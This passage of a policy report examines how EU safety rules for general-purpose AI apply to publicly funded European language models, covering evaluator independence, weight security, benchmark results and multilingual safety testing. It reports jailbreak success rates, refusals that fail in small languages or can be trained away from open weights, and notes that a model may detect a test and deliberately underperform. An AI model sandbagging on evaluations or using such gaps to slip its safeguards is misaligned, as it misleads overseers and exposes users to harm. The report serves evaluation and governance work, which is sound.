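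| Harmful manipulation | The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of powerful decision-makers | Long conversations with consenting participants, compared with a control group | Psychologists; ethics approval |

The weapons tests are probably the hardest for a university to run alone. Testers cannot ask volunteers to grow a dangerous pathogen, so they have to find harmless tasks that need the same skills. Much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is secret. The Code allows stand-ins for classified material, but someone with access to the real material would have to confirm that they are good substitutes.

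A low score can also mean that the testers did a poor job. The Code therefore expects them to bring out the model's full abilities by giving it tools, letting it work for longer or training it further on the task. They must get at least as much out of the model as the people who might realistically misuse it could. They also have to reduce the chance that the model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

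### Who tests first

The provider's own team tests the model first. Before release, the provider must normally also have independent external evaluators test it for each systemic risk. External evaluation is not required if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The AI Office then checks the work and can use its investigative powers to evaluate the model itself.

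The first draft of the Code would have given the Office a bigger role, as one of the bodies that could test a model before deployment, according to The Decoder. The European think tank interface wanted third-party testing by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code comes close to this, since it gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search.

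The second exception could matter a good deal to public developers, because a consortium that offers a small fee may get no replies from evaluators and could then release the model without any outside test. It would have to explain this in the model report and allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The AI Office should examine how much the consortium offered and how early it began looking for evaluators.

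### Scoring the external evaluators

Under the Code, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security. It must also be independent of the provider in its finances, operations and management. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on these qualities. It published a *Call for participants* (2026) in June, selected 20 organisations and presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July. Experts from 19 of the organisations attended, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the Office's report of 21 October.

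The feedback was largely positive. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence, and some raised concerns. The Office replied at the workshop and in the report, which it describes as its current view and may revise. The scores would apply to evaluators that providers hire, since the workshop did not cover the independent experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations.

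The hardest problem is that the provider chooses and usually pays its evaluator. Tech Policy Press compares this with financial auditing, where Enron paid its auditor millions in consulting fees and the auditor overlooked signs of fraud. A flat fee for a single test is less worrying than a long commercial relationship, but an evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds further gaps in AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum. Its employment check covers only whether staff work for the provider or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. One evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the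 previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

The same gaps could easily appear in the AI Office's proposal, which Bak-Coleman does not discuss. The Code's definition of independence covers ties to the provider and its associated companies, but not to its competitors. The Office seems aware of the problem with recent employment, though. In a second *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, it asks whether evaluators who work inside a company for long periods need cooling-off periods and regular rotation. It will hold a workshop on such "embedded" evaluations in January 2027.

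Public consortia will have a different problem with independence, because each research group that joins a project leaves fewer outside groups to test its model. OpenEuroLLM has 20 partners, none of which could credibly act as the external evaluator of a model the consortium builds.

### What a university-led consortium would need

#### Specialists

The Code's indicative qualifications for a tester are a PhD or comparable research experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. Universities employ many such people in biology, computer security and psychology. Universities would still have to free these staff from other work and add engineers who can get the best performance out of a model.

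The Code gives no staff numbers or costs, but it states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. If a consortium assigned two specialists to each of the four risks for 20 days, it would need 160 person-days, or about eight person-months. This excludes the engineers, the external evaluators and any second round after changes to the model.

#### Managers who do not run the research

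Under the Code, a provider can satisfy the rules on responsibility by having a committee of its supervisory body oversee the risks and a senior executive monitor them. That executive must not also lead the research or product development that creates the risks. This rule is sensible but hard to follow in a research centre, where most senior managers lead research. A consortium without its own board would probably have to use the coordinator's. The European Commission's October 2026 report on these responsibilities includes a checklist that could help. The Code also allows other arrangements if the provider defines the roles clearly.

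#### Secure facilities

Before release, the provider must protect the weights against theft. It has to plan for outside attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Expected measures include encrypting the weights, limiting physical access to the machines, reviewing access rights at least every six months and running background checks on people who can reach the weights.

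Many unrelated projects share a EuroHPC supercomputer, so the consortium would need the computing centre to carry out some of these measures. BSC has an advantage here because it runs its own machine. Background checks could also be difficult in university groups with students and visiting researchers from many countries.

A public developer may not need all these security measures, because the Code exempts a model from them if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Apertus was behind Llama 3.3, and a much larger successor could still be behind the best open models. The exemption is reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. The consortium would still need somewhere safe to keep hazardous test questions and the model's answers.

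#### Time

If a consortium finds an external evaluator during training and runs the internal and external tests at the same time, it needs about four weeks between finishing the model and releasing it, plus time to write the report. If it starts looking only when the model is finished, the search and the tests would take about eight weeks. If the results were bad, it would have to train the model further and test it again.

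Projects with a fixed allocation of computing time, such as EUROPA, would have to plan backwards from the release date to reserve some of that time for the tests and for fixing any problems that turn up.

### Allowances for smaller providers and similar models

The Code has lighter rules for small and medium-sized companies, and for companies slightly larger. They can write a less detailed model report and make one member of the supervisory body, rather than a committee, responsible for overseeing the risks. They can also ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation and with monitoring after release, although the Code says only that the Office "may" provide it.

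Most public developers probably won't qualify for these allowances. The EU's usual definition limits medium-sized companies to fewer than 250 staff and generally excludes organisations under public control. Charles University, EPFL and BSC are much larger, even though the team that builds a model may be tiny. A private company such as Tilde is more likely to qualify. The Commission could fix this by extending the allowances to small public teams, particularly the help in finding an evaluator.

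A second set of allowances covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. The existing model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, and there must be no good reason to think it unsafe. The provider must also have enough information about the existing model, including its weights, to have carried out that assessment itself. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant tests or create any materially different danger.

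A provider that meets these conditions for a risk does not need an external evaluator for that risk. If it meets them for every risk, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to the model report. It still has to identify risks, run simpler tests and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the older model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another comparison or do all the work it skipped.

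This route seems well suited to public models that are large but well behind the leaders. However, a suitable model to compare them with is hard to find. A developer's own earlier model will usually be weaker than the new one, so the new one will score too high. A foreign open-weight model may be strong enough, but its maker may not have published the training details that a full assessment would require. Fully open models are much more useful. If one European consortium completed the full assessment and published its model, data and test results, later consortia could avoid much of the work.

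### Why open weights change the task

Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot filter its answers or block abusive users, as a company running a model on its own computers can. Users can also train away the model's refusals. The Code requires safeguards to withstand this kind of tampering, taking into account how the provider releases the model.

The developer of an open model should therefore base the release decision on tests of what the model can do with its refusals removed. If that version could substantially help someone build a weapon, the refusals in the official version do little to reduce that risk. Removing dangerous material from the training data helps more, because the model never learns it, but a determined user could add some of it back. The safety margin must also allow for better tools and training methods that people will apply to the same weights years later.

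The lack of an approval step also matters much more here, because the AI Office could find a serious mistake in the report after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. A public developer could reduce this risk by sending its report several weeks early and waiting for comments, though the Code does not require this.

As another precaution, the Code suggests offering the model to selected users first and publishing the weights later. This could conflict with a funding agreement. EUROPA must publish its weights and comply with the AI Act, but it could not do both immediately if its model had systemic risk and the tests showed an unacceptable danger. The Commission should say in advance that the consortium could delay publication in that case without losing its support.

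Monitoring is also harder for open models. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how information on real-world use could add to pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The provider of an open model sees almost none of that use. It can follow public forums, software repositories and user reports, but it may first hear of a serious incident from a journalist.

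Publishing a model's weights makes outside testing easier because researchers can then study the model without asking permission. It is also one of the ways the Code lets providers give evaluators access after release.

### Which public developers have signed the Code

Domyn, which leads EUROPA, has signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in August 2026, including the European companies Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and LINAGORA. BSC, Charles University, EPFL, ETH Zurich and Tilde were not on the list.

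Their absence is weak evidence of their attitude to safety, because the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and none of their models is known to have crossed the threshold. Domyn's signature matters more because EUROPA's model could come closer to it. If the AI Office decided that another partner or the consortium itself was the provider, that provider would need to sign separately or show another way of complying.

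A public developer can also sign only part of the Code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Apertus team, which already has its own copyright policy, could also sign just that chapter if its next model crosses the threshold.

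## What public developers have tested and reported themselves

No public language model appears to have crossed the systemic-risk threshold, so any safety tests that public developers publish are voluntary, and some developers publish far more than others. The Apertus team has published scores on five safety benchmarks, a study of memorisation and the results of some manual tests. The EuroLLM and Tilde teams' reports list many benchmarks, but none for safety.

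### What the tests measure

Bias tests check whether a model relies on stereotypes. In BBQ, for instance, a model is given a situation involving people from two social groups and asked which of them did something, sometimes without enough information to tell. A model that names one of them anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

Toxicity testing covers abusive language. RealToxicityPrompts measures whether a model, given the beginning of a text, continues it with something abusive. ToxiGen, as the Apertus team used it, measures whether the model recognises statements that demean a group without openly hateful words.

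Refusal tests count how often a model complies with harmful requests. HarmBench has eight categories of request, including biological weapons, chemical weapons and cybercrime. It also tests resistance to adversarial prompts by repeating the requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

Developers test for memorisation by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and comparing its continuation with the original. Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, whether or not it would normally refuse.

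The table shows which of these tests the developers ran themselves, according to three technical reports. "Not reported" means the team doesn't list the test among its benchmarks, though it may still have run it.

| Model | Bias | Toxicity | Refusal | Adversarial prompts | Memorisation | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version (8B and 70B) | BBQ, in English | ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, in English | HarmBench, in English; LinguaSafe, in 12 languages | HarmBench jailbreaks, in English | Tested on both base models | Manual spot tests |
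| EuroLLM-22B | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| TildeOpen 30B | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Apertus on the safety benchmarks

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the assistant versions of the first Apertus and ran the same English tests on other teams' models. The table below shows some of their results. Lower scores are better in the two HarmBench columns, and higher scores are better in the other two.

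| Model | HarmBench, direct requests | HarmBench, with jailbreaks | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3 | 36.2 | 70.3 | 67.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 16.2 | 39.0 | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B (preview) | 5.3 | 8.5 | 82.3 | 66.3 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 3.4 | 6.6 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| Salamandra-7B | 10.3 | 15.4 | 81.3 | 63.9 |
| Teuken-7B | 53.3 | 43.7 | 56.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 24.7 | 41.6 | 87.4 | 72.0 |
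| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 11.6 | 12.1 | 85.9 | 78.4 |

On HarmBench, the larger Apertus model complied with about one in ten harmful requests made directly, a lower rate than Llama 3.3's. When the requests used a jailbreak, it complied more than a third of the time. These rates and its overall score of 31.9 imply that about five in six attempts used a jailbreak, so the overall score mostly measures resistance to jailbreaks.

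Eight of the eleven fully open models from other teams had better overall scores than Apertus. In their 2025 technical report, Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledged that Apertus did worse on HarmBench than most fully open models. They left that sentence out of the 2026 conference paper, although the scores are the same.

Apertus did poorly against jailbreaks partly because its developers chose not to try to make it resist them. They reasoned that anyone with the weights can remove such protection, and they expect whoever deploys the model to add filters. That is reasonable for a company with its own safety team, but a small newsroom or a canton could easily download the model without adding any.

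Apertus also did worse on ToxiGen than every open-weight model in the comparison, and the 70B version did worse than the 8B one. Guessing would score about 50 on ToxiGen, since half the statements are toxic. On RealToxicityPrompts, where lower is better, both versions scored 0.2, in line with the best models. The team used a tenth of the prompts and had a Meta model judge the answers, so this score is not comparable with published results from the standard test.

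LinguaSafe was the only safety benchmark in the Apertus tests that covered languages other than English. It covers crime, explicit content, fairness, harm and privacy, and the Apertus team weighted the results by severity. Averaged over all categories and languages, the 70B version scored about 48 and the 8B version about 51, where lower is better. The LinguaSafe paper reported scores of 21 to 45 for open-weight models but calculated them differently, so Apertus may not be worse. Only three of the benchmark's twelve languages (Czech, English and Hungarian) are official EU languages.

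### Manual tests and version 1.5

The team also tested both sizes of the first Apertus by hand. Their prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. They also covered medical disinformation, false claims about private individuals, and propaganda campaigns in languages with little training data. The team found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified delaying the release.

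The Apertus team's spot tests come closest to the Code of Practice's tests for large-scale harm. But the same team built the model, tested it and judged whether the results were good enough. The team would need an uplift study to learn whether Apertus could help a beginner make a weapon.

The list is longer for version 1.5. EPFL's technical report covers manual tests on nine topics, including offensive cybersecurity, child sexual abuse, insurgency and instructions hidden in images or audio. The tests address two of the Code's four specified risks, cyberattacks and weapons, and those on propaganda and disinformation partly cover a third, harmful manipulation. No test covers the fourth, loss of control over the model.

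The 1.5 report also covers over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. This is useful because a model that refused everything would get a perfect HarmBench score.

Apertus's developers guided part of its training with a charter of eleven principles, one of which is about preventing harm. For the first version, they had a Qwen model rate possible answers by how well they followed the charter. In their survey of Swiss residents, 91% of respondents thought chatbots should always follow the harm principle, but the survey didn't test whether Apertus does. For version 1.5, the 8B model went through an extra round of charter training that the 70B model did not, so the two sizes need separate safety tests.

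### How well Apertus avoids memorising its training data

The Apertus team planned its memorisation study before training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into the training data, each between one and 128 times. They later gave the base models the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of these passages and had them write the next 500.

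The developers compared the results with the books using Rouge-L. This is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. Two unrelated Gutenberg texts score about 0.18 because they share common words. Apertus averaged between 0.17 and 0.19 for every length of opening and every number of repetitions.

A model that has memorised a book can still score low if it gets stuck in a loop, because repetitive text matches the original poorly. This often happened when the models always chose the most likely next token, so the team repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The output was then almost as varied as the books, but the scores stayed at about 0.18.

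The method behind this is called Goldfish loss, and it leaves out about one token in fifty as a prediction target. A formula chooses which tokens to leave out based on the 50 tokens before each one, so it leaves out the same tokens in identical copies of a passage. But an extra line break in one copy can change which tokens are left out, and the model can then learn from that copy the tokens left out of the other.

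That is why the method failed on much-copied works such as the Bible. The 22 passages that Apertus reproduced closely each scored at least 0.7, meaning that at least about 350 of the passage's 500 tokens matched in order. The models seemed to have memorised passages from the first 9 trillion tokens of training better than later ones, but the later passages came from different books, which may have been harder to memorise.

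This is good evidence that the first Apertus rarely repeats long passages from books. It is weaker evidence about personal data, since a phone number is much shorter than the passages in the test. Version 1.5 has had further training, so the old results don't show what it has memorised since.

### What the Apertus team tells users

Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that further training can undo any safeguards and that the tests do not cover every language in the training data. They add that some harmful behaviour is impossible to suppress without making the model useless for certain purposes.

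The developers therefore also tried to reduce risk by filtering the training data, for example by removing the most toxic 5% of web documents in each of nine languages. The filters do not target advanced chemistry or virology, so they probably do little to keep information about weapons out of the model.

Anyone who finds a harmful answer can report it in a public online repository. According to EPFL, the team can also send updates to people who download version 1.5 from Hugging Face. The team could use these updates to warn them about a newly discovered problem, but the warning would not reach anyone who got a copy elsewhere.

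### The other public models

*EuroLLM-22B* reports benchmarks for instruction-following, general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and translation. To train the assistant, the EuroLLM team collected answers from several open models, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, and used another model to choose the best. EuroLLM probably learned at least some of its refusals from those answers. If so, its safety depends partly on choices made by the foreign companies whose models it is meant to replace.

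Bergmanis and colleagues evaluated TildeOpen on five benchmarks covering grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and knowledge. Because TildeOpen is a base model, Tilde would learn little from testing whether it refuses harmful requests. But tests of memorisation and dangerous capability would make sense, because companies will build assistants from it.

Tilde filtered the training data for safety. The team blocked pornographic websites and replaced phone numbers, bank details and other personal data with invented ones. It also excluded websites banned for spreading propaganda, then sorted the remaining Russian texts into 200 topics and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people. This took out about 5% of the Russian documents. It must also have removed ordinary history and articles supporting gay rights. To find out whether the filter worked, Tilde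 would have to test how readily the finished model repeats propaganda.

BSC trained ALIA's assistant version on about 17,500 pairs of answers about safety, a serious effort for a public project. However, the number of examples is not a measure of how often the finished model refuses harmful requests or how easily users can jailbreak it. Prelude has had no safety training, so a refusal test would add little until its developers release the assistant version.

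### Tests by other developers

The Apertus team's comparison is also an outside safety test of several European models. EuroLLM did much better than Apertus on HarmBench. Salamandra-7B, a smaller BSC model, matched the larger Apertus on direct requests and was much more resistant to jailbreaks. The Apertus developers had no obvious reason to favor the other models, and the results made their own look worse.

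The Apertus team's EuroLLM results are for a preview of EuroLLM-22B and the original EuroLLM-9B, both of which the EuroLLM team has since replaced. The final 22B model and the improved 9B model have new assistant training, so they could be safer or less safe than the versions tested. BSC also can't assume that ALIA-40B behaves like Salamandra-7B, which has less than a fifth as many parameters.

A model may also score well on HarmBench because it is less capable. Teuken-7B complied with harmful requests more often when they were stated plainly than when they were written as jailbreaks, perhaps because it is bad at following complicated instructions. It scored about 31 on two tests of instruction-following, compared with about 75 for Apertus 70B. If its developers improved its instruction-following, jailbreaks might work better on it.

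The EuroLLM team has tested Apertus in turn, but its benchmarks measured only ability.

### Openness is not a safety score

The European Open Source AI Index rates models on 14 criteria, such as whether developers publish the weights, training data and code, document the hardware, and use a recognised open-source licence. One criterion is a model card that covers evaluation, but none is about whether anyone tested the model for harm. Prelude could do well on many of these criteria even though it refuses no requests. The index shows what a developer has published, but a government choosing a model should not treat a high rating as evidence of safety.

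Openness makes safety testing easier. EPFL released a copy of Apertus 1.5 from each stage of its assistant training. An outside laboratory could run HarmBench on every copy and check, for example, whether training the model to solve maths problems had made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Do models this weak need more testing?

Five benchmarks and some manual questioning are limited testing for a model that public bodies already use, and two of the teams report no safety tests. Developers could reply that the law requires no such tests below the threshold, and that their models are too far behind the leading ones to add much danger, since someone planning an attack can already download a better one.

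Hernández-Cano and colleagues provide figures that support this reply. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Competition maths (MATH) | Coding (HumanEval, ten attempts) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 30.6 | 30.8 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B (preview) | 29.0 | 38.0 | 75.2 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.6 | 60.3 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
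| Qwen3 32B | 56.5 | 69.2 | 97.0 | 83.7 |

GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and Apertus and EuroLLM scored barely higher. Llama 3.3, released nine months before Apertus, scored almost twice as high, and the leading models now score far higher than both. ALIA was not in this comparison, but in Tilde's tests its base model scored 60.7% on translated knowledge questions, close to TildeOpen and EuroLLM and well behind Gemma 2.

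A model that struggles with GPQA questions is unlikely to give an expert much help with a biological weapon. But GPQA is only a rough guide, because it does not test practical laboratory work. HumanEval is also limited, because it tests whether a model can write short programs rather than attack a network.

Further training may also narrow the gap. The first Apertus was not trained with the reinforcement learning that many rival developers used to improve their models' maths and coding, though anyone with the weights could have added it. The Apertus team has since added it for version 1.5, which can also reason at length before answering. This reasoning mode raises the 8B model's maths scores by up to 20 points, and both model sizes use tools more effectively than before. Version 1.5 is harder to dismiss as too weak to matter, although EPFL acknowledges that fully open models still generally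 trail open-weight ones.

Public models may already be ahead in smaller languages. Apertus 70B scored 28.0 for translation from German into standard written Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, while Llama 3.3 scored 21.6. Bergmanis and colleagues report that TildeOpen makes up to ten times fewer errors per 100 words than Gemma 2 in some smaller languages. Clumsy grammar can reveal that propaganda is foreign, and a model that writes fluent Latvian or Lithuanian removes that clue. The Apertus team recognised this danger, so its manual tests included propaganda in such languages.

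The reply is therefore convincing on weapons and cyberattacks, at least for the models in these comparisons, but much less convincing on manipulation in the languages these projects were set up to serve. Developers of weak models also still need to test for bias and abusive answers, which can harm people who use an ordinary public service.

A full set of tests under the Code would be excessive for a 22-billion-parameter model that scores barely above chance on graduate-level science questions. But basic tests would take little extra work, because the Apertus team has published its evaluation code and the EuroLLM team already runs large benchmark suites. The EuroLLM team could add refusal, over-refusal and bias tests to each release, and spend most of the remaining effort on manual tests for propaganda in languages where its model is better than the alternatives.

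## Testing safety in many European languages

Public language models are meant to serve speakers of Europe's smaller languages, but most safety training and testing is in English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore answer the same request in Latvian or Maltese. How often this happens varies widely between models, and the developers of the public models have published very little about it.

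### Why a refusal may not carry over

A model learns to refuse from examples, and few of those are in small languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of them entirely in English. Public developers cover more languages, but the number falls at each stage of training and testing. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus's main training used text in 1,811 languages, while its training as an assistant used 149. Safety tests of BSC's Salamandra models concentrated on English, Spanish and Catalan (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025).

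Tokenizers also split text in smaller languages into more tokens, which probably makes this worse. A Latvian or Maltese word may be split into several fragments that the model has rarely seen together, so the model has had less chance to connect the word with danger. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) points out that the extra tokens also make safety examples in small languages more expensive to produce.

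A model can also understand a request and still fail to refuse it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal activity that goes with refusing in English and found that most models showed less than a tenth of it when prompted in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. The paper suggests that the models recognise the topic but don't connect it to their safety training. Most EU languages have far more text online than these four, so the effect is probably weaker in them, though Maltese may be closer to Swahili than to German in this respect.

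### How large the gap is

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which a widely used model's safeguards failed on less than 1% of unsafe prompts in English and on 79% in languages with little training data.

The most useful recent test for Europe is RefusEU, which Krasnodębska and colleagues built for 12 official EU languages. It has 1,400 harmful prompts per language, spread evenly over 14 categories such as fraud, hate and indiscriminate weapons. The table shows how often two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer.

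| Language | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| German | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| French | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Polish | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Portuguese | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Slovak | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Czech | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Lithuanian | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| Slovenian | 33.7 | 7.4 |
| Latvian | 34.6 | 5.6 |

The small Llama model gave harmful answers to about one in three prompts in Latvian and Slovenian, and to almost none in English. The large Llama model's rate was only about two percentage points higher in Latvian than in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to at most 2% of prompts in every language. It almost always refused in English, whatever the language of the prompt. These results are limited because AI models wrote the prompts and graded the answers, and because the Llama models date from 2024. The 12 languages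 tested do not include Maltese.

Newer models from the leading companies show hardly any safety gap between languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test in ten languages on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The rate of unsafe answers was 24.5% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% across English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could be due to chance. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap was within one percentage point.

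*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models' safety scores on 670 English prompts and on 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both, and the other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Because the four-language score includes English, the gap between English and the other three languages is a third larger than these differences, or about 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

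A large gap is therefore avoidable, at least for developers with as much money as OpenAI or Google. That is not very reassuring about public models. Prelude 9B, EuroLLM-9B and the smaller Apertus are close in size to the Llama model that did very badly in Latvian. They were trained on a much wider range of European languages than most models, which may help, but only testing can show whether it does.

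Training in more languages can reduce the gap. Krasnodębska and colleagues used only English examples to teach the 70B model to refuse, and it then gave harmful answers to 5.1% of prompts on average across the 12 languages. With examples in all 12 languages, the figure was 0.5%, although this version also had 12 times as many examples. The 8B model gave harmful answers slightly more often with the multilingual examples (3.5%) than with the English ones (2.5%), but English-only training made it much more likely to reply in the wrong language.

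### The joint exercises of the AI safety institutes

A network of government testing bodies has run three joint exercises. The United States, the UK and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The pilot tested a Llama model on maths, reading and general knowledge, and showed that the institutes needed to align their methods (Korea AISI).

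Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which tested safety across languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, though the institutes used only part of it in some languages. Human graders found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly within 10% to 15% of those in English, and on privacy, several languages had better results than English.

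An AI model also graded every answer, and the institutes compared its grades with those of people who knew the language. The two sets of grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The most common disagreement arose when the automated grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In Farsi, the grader tended to miss refusals that came later in the answer. In one French test, a model said that it could not reveal a password and then named it, and the grader counted the password as safe. Vij and colleagues conclude that automated grading is a useful baseline but still needs human oversight.

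France's institute wrote the chapter on French and found that the human and automated graders agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. The main report gives an overall disagreement rate of 8.3% for French. The two figures may measure different things, since the graders disagreed more often about what was a refusal.

The EU took part too, but the exercise covered only two official EU languages, English and French, so it provides no evidence about the other 22. The European Commission and France also joined the third exercise, on AI agents, along with several other members of the group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026).

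### Building a test in a small language

#### Writing the prompts

The cheapest method is to machine-translate an English test. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) warns that this introduces more errors the less text a language has online, which makes comparisons between languages unreliable. In a safety test, a translation error can make a harmful request harmless. Kanepajs and colleagues machine-translated 100 harmful prompts into each of the 24 official EU languages. They checked 19 Latvian prompts that models had answered and found that two had become harmless in translation. Such errors could explain part of their main result, that two of the five models they tested complied more often in languages with less text online.

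Native speakers can write prompts the way people really talk. Vij and colleagues caution that their Farsi prompts are formal and may not reflect everyday speech. But if each language has its own prompts, a difference in scores may come from the prompts rather than the model. A sensible test would have a shared core of carefully translated prompts for comparison and a separate set of prompts written locally for each language.

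#### Adapting them to the country

Translators in the joint exercise were told to leave names unchanged, which produced prompts that mixed languages. The institutes now recommend adapting names, places and literary references. Laws also differ between countries, so one prompt about copying a T.S. Eliot poem no longer involved anything illegal in Canada, where the copyright had expired. The prompt would still work in the EU, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death.

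Adaptation matters most for harmful manipulation. A test of election propaganda in Latvian needs to include real Latvian parties and disputes, so whoever adapts it must follow the country's politics as well as speak the language.

#### Telling safety from inability

A model may look very safe in Maltese only because it barely understands the language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write Yoruba well enough to do the same. One model in the joint exercise answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. Testers should include harmless tasks of similar difficulty in each language to tell whether the model could have carried out the harmful ones.

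#### Grading the answers

Automated graders cover more languages than they used to. The safety classifier Qwen3Guard handles 119, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that such tools rely substantially on machine-translated English data. They may therefore miss the same local expressions that the translated prompts leave out.

In small tests, a few wrong labels can change the result. The Yoruba test found harmful answers to 24% of one group of prompts, but that was six answers out of 25. A machine labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the labels. Even if all six labels were right, the margin of error runs from 12% to 43%.

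Counting refusals isn't enough either. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), which examines how AI models respond to the coercive control of women, found that most of the harm in Hindi and Chinese came from what the models wrote when they complied. Graders therefore need to be fluent enough in the language to read the whole answer.

#### Measuring agreement

Two people should grade some of the same answers independently, to show whether the instructions are clear. Simple agreement can flatter them, because most answers are usually safe. If each grader marks 95% of answers as safe, they would agree about 90.5% of the time by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²). Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

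κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only about 0.16, which is poor. For a language with few speakers, there may be no second evaluator. Even Farsi, with over 60 million native speakers, had only one evaluator in the joint exercise.

### What a test in all 24 languages would take

Suppose an evaluator wrote 200 prompts for each of the Code's four specified risks and ran every prompt five times in every official EU language:

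24 languages × 4 risks × 200 prompts × 5 repeats = 96,000 responses

Getting the responses is cheap. Kanepajs and colleagues paid about $135 for 24,000 responses in 2024, so 96,000 would cost about $540 at the same price.

Checking one in twenty responses by hand means reading 4,800, or 200 per language. If each took three minutes and two people graded it, the work would take 480 hours, or 64 working days of seven and a half hours. With two graders per language, that is only ten hours for each of the 48. Finding them is harder, because some responses concern biology or hacking, and grading those requires knowing the subject as well as the language. A Maltese speaker might have to translate them for a specialist, which would take much longer than three minutes per response.

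Preparing the prompts would take more work than grading the sample. Translating the test's 800 English prompts into 23 languages would produce 18,400 translations, about three times as many as in the joint exercise. At ten minutes each, translating and adapting them would take nearly 3,100 hours, or almost two years for one person. Evaluators could reuse the prompts for later models as long as they kept them secret.

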